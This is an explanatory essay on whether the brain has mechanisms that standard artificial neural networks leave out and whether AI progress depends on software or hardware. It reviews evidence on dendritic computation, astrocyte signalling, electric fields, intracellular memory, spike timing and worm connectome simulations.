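# Does the brain have features that computers lack, and is AI progress a matter of software or hardware?

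## What do the two claims say?

Brains and digital computers are both physical systems that turn incoming signals into behaviour. Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, the same decade in which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical switches. People have compared brains and computers ever since, and have disagreed about what a computer would need to match a mind.

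The missing-feature claim is that the brain contains physical mechanisms that computers lack, or that the usual computer models of the brain leave out. The software claim is that the machines are good enough, or nearly so, and that people have lacked the right program to run on them. Alan Turing made a similar claim in 1950. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He added that other people believed AI required much faster machines as well as new ideas.

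The missing-feature claim concerns what brains contain. The software claim concerns what holds the machines back, so a person can accept both. Suppose the brain learns by some chemical process that nobody has yet described, and that a researcher then describes it well enough to write it as a program for an ordinary laptop. The brain had a feature that the models lacked, and the remedy was software. A person can also reject both claims, and think that present methods already capture everything that matters and only need bigger machines. That makes four combinations:

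| | Software is the bottleneck | Hardware is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| **Brains have a feature that models lack** | The feature is a method, such as a way of learning, and existing computers could run it | The feature needs a different kind of device, or costs too much to simulate on existing ones |
| **Brains have no such feature** | Existing computers would do, but nobody has written the right program | Existing methods would do, but nobody has run them on a large enough scale |

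McCarthy belongs at the bottom left. He held that programs lacked certain "intellectual mechanisms", but he expected AI to organise these differently from people, so nobody had to copy the biology. The later critics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, both AI researchers, are harder to place. They have argued that current algorithms lack something crucial for general intelligence. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that such arguments can be read as suggesting that a different program will work, which would put these critics in the left-hand column too.

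"Hardware" can mean many more chips, or a new kind of circuit that works with continuously varying voltages. Evidence that AI needs more chips is not evidence that it needs a new kind of circuit. The split between software and hardware is also a matter of degree. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data.

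### Neurons, artificial units and compute

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the sending cell usually releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the cell's fibre to the synapses at the far end. Synapses differ in strength, and neuroscientists attribute much of learning to changes in that strength.

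The artificial unit, the building block of today's neural networks, keeps the outline of this and little else:

y = f(w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ + b)

The inputs x₁ to xₙ are numbers that represent incoming signals. Each weight w represents a synapse's strength, and a negative weight lowers the total. The bias b shifts the threshold, and the activation function f turns the total into the output y. The neuroscientist Anil Seth explains in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that in McCulloch and Pitts's version, the output was 1 if the total exceeded a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Later designers preferred smoother functions because they made the networks easier to train.

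If a unit has two inputs, both with a weight of 1, a bias of −1.5, and an f that gives 1 for any positive total, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. With a bias of −0.5, the same unit computes OR. Networks of such units can carry out any combination of logical operations, and with unlimited memory attached they can run any algorithm. However, the formula has no term for when a spike arrives, the chemistry around the synapse, or the work a cell does to keep itself alive.

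Training is the process that sets the weights. A program starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, measures the error, and calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes those changes and moves on to the next example. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, using an enormous amount of writing.

All of this is arithmetic, so it can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. A unit with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, or 2,000 FLOP, before it applies f. Compute is the total number of FLOP used to train or run a system, whereas FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP per second. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A machine a hundred times slower can do the same work in a hundred days if it has enough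 memory.

Hardware is the physical machine. Software is whatever engineers can copy from one machine to another, including the program, the training method and the finished weights. Better software often achieves the same result with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an earlier estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. At that rate, a result that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴ two years later.

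Seth points out that human designers imposed the clean split between hardware and software on computers, and that brains have no such split. When a synapse grows stronger, both what the brain has learned and its physical structure change. An artificial network stores the equivalent of that strength as a number, which anyone can copy. So a physical feature of the brain may be software in a computer, and if the brain uses molecules to do something, that does not by itself show that a computer needs new hardware to do it.

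### Needed for what?

If the brain has a feature that models lack, that feature might be necessary for performing a task, for learning it efficiently, or for being conscious.

Smell is an example of how a feature of the brain could matter for performance. Campero and colleagues note that the exact timing of spikes may carry information about odours that the average firing rate does not. If two odours set off the same number of spikes per second in the same cells, but in a different order, a model that records only the rates could not tell them apart, however large it is or however long it is trained. Timing would then be a feature that the task requires.

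A child learns to talk from about a hundred million words or fewer, while developers train large language models on trillions. The model can still converse, so conversation doesn't require whatever the child has and the model lacks, though that may be what lets the child learn from so few words. McCarthy's general rule for such cases was that when computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, their designers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. His own example was chess, where programs lacked a mechanism that human players have and made up for it by doing thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times as much in the case of IBM's Deep Blue.

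The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a creature as conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that creature. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden holds that the brain's electromagnetic field binds colour, shape and place into a single experience, and he predicts that AI built on conventional computing will never be conscious. Campero and colleagues point out that, under field theories of this kind, much of the brain's information processing can still run through ordinary neurons and synapses. If McFadden is right, a computer without such a field might do much of what a person does without feeling anything.

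A high test score therefore counts against the idea that a feature the computer lacks is necessary for the tested task. It doesn't show whether the feature would have made learning more efficient, and it is evidence about consciousness only if we also assume some link between experience and performance. There may be such a link. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, treats intelligence and consciousness as distinct concepts but allows that consciousness may be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. Some forms of consciousness may also require intelligence. For example, to feel regret rather than just disappointment, a creature plausibly has to be able to compare courses of action.

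Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the substrate (the physical material that performs them). Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, presents them as opposites, but neither settles whether today's machines could be conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that conventional hardware cannot perform some forms of computation, such as analogue computation, so a functionalist might still deny that present computers could be conscious. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth's position with that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who regard life itself as computational. If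 they are right, consciousness could depend on life and still be achievable through computation.

Biological naturalists also disagree about what computers could do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes the view that ordinary computers could never match even a frog's behaviour from the view that they could match it and still not be conscious. An ordinary computer that behaved like a frog would refute the first view but not the second.

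### Left out, or impossible to compute?

An unmodelled mechanism is a process in the brain that present artificial networks or brain simulations leave out, though they might be able to include it. A non-computable process is one that no digital computer could reproduce to any required accuracy, however much time and memory it had. Some mathematical problems are known to be non-computable. Turing proved, for example, that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. It is much less clear whether anything in a brain is non-computable, and many arguments that computers cannot reproduce a mechanism are based only on evidence that it is unmodelled.

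Seth lists neurotransmitters that drift freely between cells, along with electromagnetic fields and fine-grained timing, among brain functions that could be "non-computational". He is using Turing's definition of computation, which covers step-by-step operations on separate symbols, whereas diffusion is continuous. But he also says that modellers routinely use digital computers to approximate continuous processes, though the match is generally not exact.

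The approximation is simple enough to write down. Divide a line of fluid into small cells and let cᵢ be the concentration of the chemical in cell i. At each time step the program replaces cᵢ with

cᵢ + r(cᵢ₋₁ − 2cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁)

where r depends on how fast the chemical spreads, on the width of the cells and on the length of the step. A cell with less of the chemical than its neighbours gains some, and a cell with more loses some. If the programmer halves the width of the cells and quarters the time step, the error shrinks to about a quarter, and the programmer can go on until it is as small as anyone asks. The cost climbs quickly. In three dimensions each halving means eight times as many cells and four times as many steps, so 32 times the compute. Diffusion is missing from the formula for the artificial unit, then, but it is not non-computable. The worst that can happen is that simulating it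 across a whole brain costs more than anyone can pay, and that is a shortage of compute.

An argument that goes from "networks leave this out" to "no computer could do it" also needs the premise that no approximation, however fine, would be good enough. For consciousness, Campero and colleagues distinguish between the claim that it involves something non-computable, objections about the brain's physical make-up, and the claim that it is computable in principle but would take an impractical amount of computation.

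"The brain is not a computer" invites the same confusion. Piccinini (2007) explains in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that the brain might compute functions that Turing's machines cannot, or it might not compute at all, any more than a stomach does. Only the first would by itself put the brain's workings beyond the reach of digital computers, since scientists routinely use them to simulate things that do not compute, such as the weather.

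Simulation has limits. Piccinini notes that a model of a chaotic system soon drifts away from the real one, and that a model of a random system can show which courses are possible but not which one the system will take. These limits would prevent anyone from predicting exactly what one person's brain will do next week. They matter less for a machine that only has to behave competently, because it does not need to follow any particular brain's path. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, nobody knows whether a digital computer could simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.

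### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of AI depend on which combination is true. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a measure from the evaluation group METR: the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by how long it would take a person. That length has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has compute. In their model, spending on compute also helps researchers discover better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would slow software progress too. But if McCarthy was right, one good idea could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do on existing machines. And if some task needs a feature that only a new kind of device can supply, AI won't be able to do it until somebody builds that device, even with more chips and better programs.

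A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, and that depends mainly on whether it is conscious. A conscious AI might suffer, and Seth argues that its makers would have created a new moral subject, which arguably ought to have rights. He also argues that if people grant rights to a system that only seems conscious, they limit their ability to control it or switch it off, and nobody benefits.

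## What does the brain do that artificial neural networks leave out?

Artificial neural networks model a neuron as a single point where all the inputs arrive together. Real neurons have branches and complex chemistry, respond differently depending on their past activity, and sit among other kinds of cell. The evidence that these features matter for what a brain can do is uneven. Researchers have observed some of the mechanisms in living animals, others only in slices of brain kept alive in a dish, and a few mostly in computer models.

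Critics of artificial networks often argue against the Neuron Doctrine, the idea that spikes are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition. Campero and colleagues note that someone can reject this doctrine and still think a digital machine could be conscious, because the brain's other mechanisms may only narrow down which algorithms would produce consciousness. The same holds for intelligence, so for each mechanism it matters whether ordinary software could include it and how much compute that would take.

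### Dendrites

A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, branches that spread out from the cell body. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, review the evidence that dendrites process these signals as well as carry them. Neuroscientists used to think of dendrites as passive cables, in which each signal faded on its way to the cell body, which added up whatever arrived. But a branch can produce its own spike when enough neighbouring synapses are active together. One kind of spike depends on NMDA receptors, channels that open only if the neurotransmitter glutamate binds to them while the local voltage is already raised. One synapse acting alone has little effect, but several together can set off a local spike that lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and covers about 30 micrometres of branch. The branch thus performs roughly an AND operation before the cell body adds up its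 inputs.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much this adds. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. As a check, they first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a much simpler model that sums its inputs, leaks a little, and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated that model almost perfectly. Every plain, fully connected network failed to imitate the detailed neuron, but a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which also received the recent history of the inputs, succeeded. Given one moment when the simulated neuron fired and one when it didn't, this network scored the firing moment higher about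 99% of the time.

Seven layers of 128 units make 896 in total, and ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre of Beniaguev and his co-authors, equates one cortical neuron with roughly 600 to 900 point neurons. Beniaguev and his co-authors traced most of the complexity to the NMDA receptors. Human neurons seem to be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size imitated human cells less accurately than rat cells, which have smaller dendritic trees and NMDA receptors that respond less sharply.

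The figure of 900 may overstate how much useful computation the cell does. The network had to reproduce everything the simulated cell did in response to random input, including any details that the rest of the brain ignores. Predicting the drips from a leaky tap might also take a large network, though nobody thinks the tap is computing. ELSC leaves open which of these capabilities the brain uses. Seven layers was what worked among the designs the researchers tried, so a better design might be smaller.

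#### Exclusive-or in a single cell

A more specific claim concerns exclusive-or, the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single artificial unit with a threshold cannot compute it, and the proof is short. Suppose that the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or it would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so b ≤ 0.
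- Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is zero or positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than 0. But the last condition requires it to be 0 or less, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four conditions.

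Three units can compute exclusive-or. One computes OR, one computes AND, and both feed a third unit with weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, so the third unit switches on only when OR is on and AND is off. Textbooks treat exclusive-or as the simplest task that needs more than one layer.

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) found a way that a single cell might compute exclusive-or. They recorded from dendrites in living slices of human cortex and saw an unfamiliar kind of calcium spike. Unlike most spikes, which are all-or-nothing, these were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and shrank when it was stronger. If either of two inputs is enough to reach the threshold alone, both together overshoot it and the response dies away, so the dendrite responds to either input but not to both.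 The proof above doesn't apply because it assumes that a unit stays on once its total has passed the threshold.

Gidon's group recorded the unusual spikes in brain slices but demonstrated the exclusive-or in a simulation built to match those recordings, as Li, Sun and Zang (2026) point out in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*. Li's group then tested how robust the effect is, also by simulation. In their model, the strength of the calcium current halves for about every 8 millivolts the dendrite is above threshold when the spike begins. When spikes arrived at random moments, two active inputs held the voltage so high that the cell stopped firing, and the full exclusive-or pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs under each condition they tried. When all the synapses fired at the same instant, the pattern failed completely because the voltage fell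 too soon to stop the cell from firing. They say this still needs to be tested in real neurons.

The evidence for dendritic computation is weaker in living animals than in brain slices. *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen years of recordings from awake animals in which local dendritic activity was fairly modest. In the paper's own experiment, mice ran on a treadmill through virtual corridors while a microscope tracked calcium in 34 active neurons of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Activity in the branches mostly followed the cell body, though less closely further out, and a minority of events were much larger in the branch, as if they had started there. *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues,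 2026) found that a lone synaptic signal barely reaches the cell body in a mouse's cortex, whereas several together do. So inputs have to combine, but they may simply add up. Matthew Larkum, who led the work on human dendritic calcium spikes, said in comments published by ECN Berlin that researchers lack information on how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

Software can include dendrites, since most of this evidence comes from software. To get exclusive-or from one artificial unit, a programmer only has to choose an f that gives 1 for middling totals and 0 for high ones, which adds almost no computation. Imitating the whole cell takes more. In the seven-layer network, the links between hidden layers alone need at least 6 × 128 × 128 multiplications and as many additions, or about 200,000 FLOP for each simulated millisecond. That is a hundred times what a unit with 1,000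 inputs needs for one update. The detailed simulation that the network replaced needs far more computation, because it solves thousands of equations for one cell, and the network ran several orders of magnitude faster. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) trained artificial networks for the same purpose, because realistic cells had taken too much computation to simulate in large circuits.

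### Chemicals that act outside the synapse

Unlike an ordinary neurotransmitter, a neuromodulator spreads through a region of the brain and changes how strongly the cells there respond, like a volume control. Noradrenaline, which the brain releases during arousal, is one example, as are dopamine and serotonin. Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, can play a similar role. Researchers have known since the 1940s that noradrenaline changes behaviour, and nobody seriously doubts that neuromodulation happens in living animals. Because of neuromodulation, a complete wiring diagram would not predict what a brain does. Researchers have even found neurons in a tiny worm that signal to each other with no synapse between them.

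Researchers discovered more recently that some of this goes through astrocytes, star-shaped cells that neuroscientists long thought of as support for neurons. Astrocytes have internal calcium levels that rise and fall over seconds or minutes, but they don't fire spikes. One human astrocyte can reach as many as 2 million synapses, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026).

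In 1989 a graduate student, Steve Finkbeiner, added glutamate to astrocytes in a dish and saw waves of calcium pass from cell to cell. He and his colleagues suggested that astrocytes might form a signalling system of their own. Later experiments cast doubt on this idea. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, a 2014 review, describes genetic experiments on mouse brain slices in which researchers raised or lowered calcium in astrocytes and saw no notable change in nearby synapses. It suggests that the method of stimulation may explain these results.

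Three papers in *Science* in May 2025 made the case much stronger. The one on living animals is *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025). Norepinephrine is the American name for noradrenaline. Zebrafish larvae normally swim to hold their position in a current. The researchers fixed each larva in gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it to simulate drifting. Some of the time, the larva's swimming moved the stripes as it would in open water. When swimming had no effect on the stripes, the larva struggled harder, then eventually gave up and stayed still for tens of seconds.

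Neurons that release noradrenaline drive both stages. Blocking the noradrenaline receptors that raise calcium in the astrocyte-like cells made the larvae less likely to give up, though they still struggled. The astrocyte-like cells release ATP, a molecule better known as a cell's fuel. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP into adenosine, which excites neurons that suppress swimming. Larvae treated with caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, gave up less.

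*Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of another of the *Science* papers, reports the same chemical route in slices of mouse hippocampus, where noradrenaline weakens synapses. Noradrenaline worked as well as before when the researchers deleted the relevant receptor from most of the neurons, but the effect vanished when they deleted it from the astrocytes instead. This contradicts the textbook explanation that noradrenaline weakens the synapses by acting on neurons directly. The result is clean, but it covers only one effect in one region, in tissue cut from the brain.

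The fly study also used isolated tissue for its main recordings. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* reports that astrocytes from fly larvae responded to dopamine, glutamate and other signals only after researchers exposed the cells to the insect equivalent of noradrenaline. Mouse astrocytes can behave similarly. In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, cultured astrocytes with an added glutamate receptor barely reacted to glutamate alone, but when noradrenaline was also present, they made much more c-Fos, a protein that marks recent activity.

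A program could include a rough version of the zebrafish mechanism with one extra number, a, which it updates at each time step:

a ← (1 − λ)a + n

Here n is the noradrenaline released after a failed swim, and λ sets how quickly the tally a fades. When the tally passes a threshold, the program turns down the units that drive swimming. Because astrocytes are slow and each one serves many synapses, a program could share one tally among thousands of connections and update it a few times a second, which would add almost no computation. Simulating the spread of each chemical through the fluid would take far more, for the same reasons as the diffusion calculation described earlier.

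Knowing what rule to write is currently the harder part. Kevin Guttenplan, who worked on the fly study, told The Transmitter that high calcium in the astrocytes he studied excited neurons, whereas in earlier work it had inhibited them.

### Weak electric fields

When current flows in and out of a neuron, it creates a small electric field in the surrounding fluid, and that field slightly shifts the voltage of neighbouring cells. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. In uniform tissue, a current I entering the fluid at one point changes the voltage at distance r by I/(4πσr), where σ is the tissue's conductivity. One cell's effect is tiny, but the effects of thousands of synchronized cells can add up.

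Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, tested how electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields they applied changed the voltage of a resting cell by less than half a millivolt, far too little to make it fire. But when the cell was already firing, slow fields could synchronize its spikes with their rhythm. So fields may affect when neurons fire, even if they rarely determine whether they fire.

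The clearest case in living animals comes from insects. Chih-Ying Su, John Carlson and colleagues (2012) showed in *Non-synaptic inhibition between grouped neurons in an olfactory circuit* that smell neurons packed into the same hair on a fruit fly's antenna can silence each other without any synapse between them. It is much harder to show that a mammal's brain depends on its own electric fields, because nobody can switch off the field without also disturbing the currents that produce it. These experiments are far from enough to establish McFadden's theory that the field unifies conscious experience.

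Fields are straightforward to simulate. Calculating the effect of every neuron on every other would take a million calculations per time step for a thousand neurons, and a trillion for a million neurons. Engineers avoid this by calculating the field on a grid and looking up its value at each neuron's position, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tissue.

### Memory inside cells

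The psychologist C. R. Gallistel thinks most neuroscientists are looking for memories in the wrong place, the strengths of synapses. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), he and Adam Philip King based their argument on what animals can do. A desert ant, for example, wanders in search of food and then runs straight home. To do that, it must keep a running total of how far it has gone in each direction and read that total when it turns back. A computer does this by storing a number at an address in memory. In their view, a synaptic strength is a poor substitute because it blends the effects of many experiences and no known process reads it back as a distance. They suggested that cells store such numbers in molecules.

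The ant's behaviour doesn't show where it keeps the number. Networks can also hold a number in their ongoing activity, as a pattern that shifts when the animal moves. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei (2018) trained ordinary artificial networks to track position this way, without a separate register for it.

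The best experimental support for Gallistel's view comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that help to time movements. If a puff of air to the eye repeatedly follows a tone, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells normally fire steadily and prevent the blink, but after training they pause at the right moment to allow it. The usual explanation is that other neurons become active at different times after the tone, and the Purkinje cell learns which of them to respond to.

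Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, ruled out that possibility as far as they could. In ferrets with disconnected forebrains, they replaced the tone with electrical stimulation of the fibres that feed the Purkinje cell, so that the input carried no useful pattern in time. The cells still learned to pause at the trained interval, a few hundred milliseconds at most, even when a drug blocked inhibition from neighbouring cells. The cells therefore seem to measure time by themselves. However, the experiment did not identify the molecule that stores the interval. Stimulating a bundle of fibres also excites other cells, so a circuit may still contribute.

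The RNA experiments are more striking but weaker as evidence. In *RNA from trained Aplysia can induce an epigenetic engram for long-term sensitization in untrained Aplysia* (2018), Alexis Bédécarrats, David Glanzman and colleagues gave electric shocks to the tails of *Aplysia*, a large sea slug. Shocked slugs pull in their siphon for much longer when something touches it. The team injected RNA from the nervous systems of these slugs into slugs that had never been shocked. A day later, the recipients held their siphons in for around 40 seconds after a touch, compared with a few seconds for slugs given RNA from unshocked donors.

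Sensitisation is a very simple kind of memory, though. A sensitised slug need not have any record of what happened or when. The RNA also made sensory neurons in a dish more excitable, so it may only have raised their sensitivity, as a hormone might. Similar claims in the 1960s that RNA could transfer learning between flatworms did not hold up well when others tried to repeat them. A convincing test would be to transfer a specific memory, such as which of two places is dangerous.

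If Gallistel is right, the brain has a memory it can write to and read from, which the simplest artificial networks lack but every laptop has. With little extra computation, software could give each unit a learned delay by storing one number and running a counter, and it could copy the sea slug's jumpiness by changing one bias. So even if memory inside cells turns out to be a good reason to doubt the usual models, it gives little reason to think that computers lack something the brain has.

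### Spikes in continuous time

A standard artificial unit has no clock, and if time matters at all, it advances in fixed steps, whereas a neuron can fire at any moment. Barn owls use the exact timing of spikes to locate sounds. *A circuit for detection of interaural time differences in the brain stem of the barn owl* (Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi, 1990) traced how the owl compares when spikes from its two ears arrive, with a precision well below a millisecond. How much the cortex relies on exact timing during thought is less certain. Li's simulations show that a dendrite may compute one thing with scattered inputs and another with simultaneous ones.

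Digital computers don't have to cut time into coarse slices to model this. Suppose that a neuron's voltage v leaks away at a rate set by a constant τ. When a spike arrives, the program works out the time Δt since the last one, replaces v with

v × e^(−Δt/τ) + w

and checks whether the new value has passed the threshold. In between, it does nothing. It can store each arrival time to about sixteen digits, which is finer than anything a noisy cell could respond to.

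If a neuron has 1,000 inputs that each fire five times a second, updating its sum only when an input fires takes 5,000 small updates a second. Recomputing the full sum every millisecond would take 2 million FLOP a second. But the graphics chips that run most AI are built for large, regular blocks of arithmetic and handle scattered events badly, so the method that needs less arithmetic can still run more slowly.

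### Learning from local signals

Most programs use backpropagation to work out how each weight should change during training. This method traces the error in the final output backwards through the layers. According to Hu's group, many researchers doubt that brains do this, because feedback connections would have to mirror the forward ones and cells would have to carry precise error signals back across many layers. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019) treats it as an open question how a brain might implement backpropagation.

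A local rule changes each synapse using only signals available nearby. In the cortex, many neurons receive sensory input mostly on the lower branches of their dendrites, and feedback from other regions mostly on the upper ones. In some models the cell treats the mismatch between the two as its own error signal:

Δw = η × (feedback − prediction) × x

where x is the activity of the input, η is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and the prediction comes from the lower branches. Anatomists have good evidence for the separation of inputs, but the learning rule itself remains largely a proposal from modellers.

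A different local rule has direct support in living animals. Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire only when a mouse is in a particular spot. Raus Balind's group recounts earlier experiments showing that one long calcium event spreading through a cell's dendrites can give the cell a new preferred spot, because the event changes synapses that were active within a few seconds of it. The older rule, that neurons which fire together strengthen their connection, could not explain changes across a gap that long. The new rule may not hold everywhere, even within the hippocampus. In the region that Raus Balind's group studied, these long events produced new preferred spots only a few times.

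To include this in software, a programmer gives each synapse a trace that jumps when the synapse is active and fades over a few seconds. When the long event comes, the program changes every weight in proportion to its trace. Storing this second number for each connection roughly doubles the memory, and the updates need a little more arithmetic. Backpropagation also needs extra memory, since the program must keep the results from each layer until it has worked its way back. Hu and colleagues accept that backpropagation remains highly effective on conventional computers with plenty of shared memory, so AI developers have had little pressure to replace it.

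### Tissue that wears down and regrows

A chip is physically almost the same after a calculation as before it, but a synapse uses up some of its vesicles each time it signals. These are tiny packets of neurotransmitter that the cell has to refill or replace. Under heavy use the synapse runs short of them and its signals weaken, which physiologists call synaptic fatigue. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (Díaz Cisternas, 2026) builds on this to propose that neural tissue consumes its own structure as it computes, that its settings drift as a result, and that the brain has to go offline in sleep to restore them. Synaptic fatigue is well established, but this theory of sleep is one researcher's proposal among several.

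The structure changes over longer periods too. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, small bumps on a dendrite that can grow, shrink or vanish. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* describes a study of living mice in which sharper microscopes showed that about 40% of the spines turned over within four days. Earlier, blurrier images had suggested only a small percentage. The 40% figure is for one part of the hippocampus, and other regions may be steadier. Some of the change accompanies learning. When animals practise a new movement, the motor cortex forms and eliminates more spines. In most artificial networks, the connections stay fixed and only their strengths change.

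A program can represent fatigue with one more number per synapse, R, the fraction of vesicles ready for use. If each spike uses 40% of the available vesicles and spikes come too fast for R to recover, the signals shrink from full strength to 60%, then to 36%. When spikes are further apart, R climbs back towards 1 between them. A program can also add and delete connections, but this takes extra bookkeeping and disrupts the regular layout that makes graphics chips fast.

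Díaz Cisternas observes that an engineer can stop a numerical simulation, save its state, switch off the power and resume days later as though no time had passed. The same would be true of a simulation that included fatigue and regrowth. The numbers representing the vesicles would fall and recover without changing the chip.

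## How well do simplified models predict real nervous systems?

Researchers can test whether the mechanisms that simplified models leave out matter. They build a network of simple units from a map of an animal's nervous system, stimulate the network, and compare its response with the animal's. If neuropeptides or branching dendrites shape the animal's response, a model without them should predict that response incorrectly, and researchers can measure the error.

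A connectome is a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses. To make one, neuroscientists slice a preserved brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph the sections with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one section to the next. The map doesn't give the strength of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to guess those numbers, take them from other experiments, or adjust them until the model behaves as expected. The more they adjust these numbers, the less we can learn about the wiring from a good match with the real nervous system.

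### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm with about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring, or connectome, in 1986. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well this wiring predicts the flow of signals. They engineered worms so that a laser could activate any one neuron while a fluorescent protein showed activity in the others. Every 30 seconds, they activated a neuron in the head of an immobilised worm. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

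They then simulated the same experiment. The simulation took the strength of each connection from the synapse count, inferred from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and let signals travel along every path through the network. Where it predicted a large response, the real response did tend to be larger. But it was bad at predicting how strongly each neuron would respond. The measure of agreement was

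R² = 1 − Σ(y − mx)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where x is the predicted response for a pair, y is the measured response, ȳ is the average of the measured responses, and m is a scaling factor chosen to give the best match. A perfect prediction scores 1. The wiring-based simulation scored below 0, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

Synapse counts only roughly indicate how strong a connection is, so Randi's group next fitted the strength and sign of every connection in the connectome to the measurements, without adding new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

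Part of the reason is that neurons also signal outside synapses. The group repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other chemicals. Fewer pairs of neurons responded in these worms, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better than in normal worms. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron with receptors for its peptides would barely respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only outside synapses, about as quickly as other pairs do.

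The mutants are good evidence that a mechanism missing from standard models affects what a nervous system does from second to second. But this mechanism explains only part of the mismatch. The 53 pairs are about 4% of the functional connections (probably an underestimate, because the criteria were strict), and the wiring still predicted the mutants' responses poorly. Some of the remaining error may come from wrong assumptions about how fast each cell reacts. Some is noise, since the group measured certain pairs only once and a pair's response often varied between trials. The engineered worms also crawled at only about a seventh of the normal speed.

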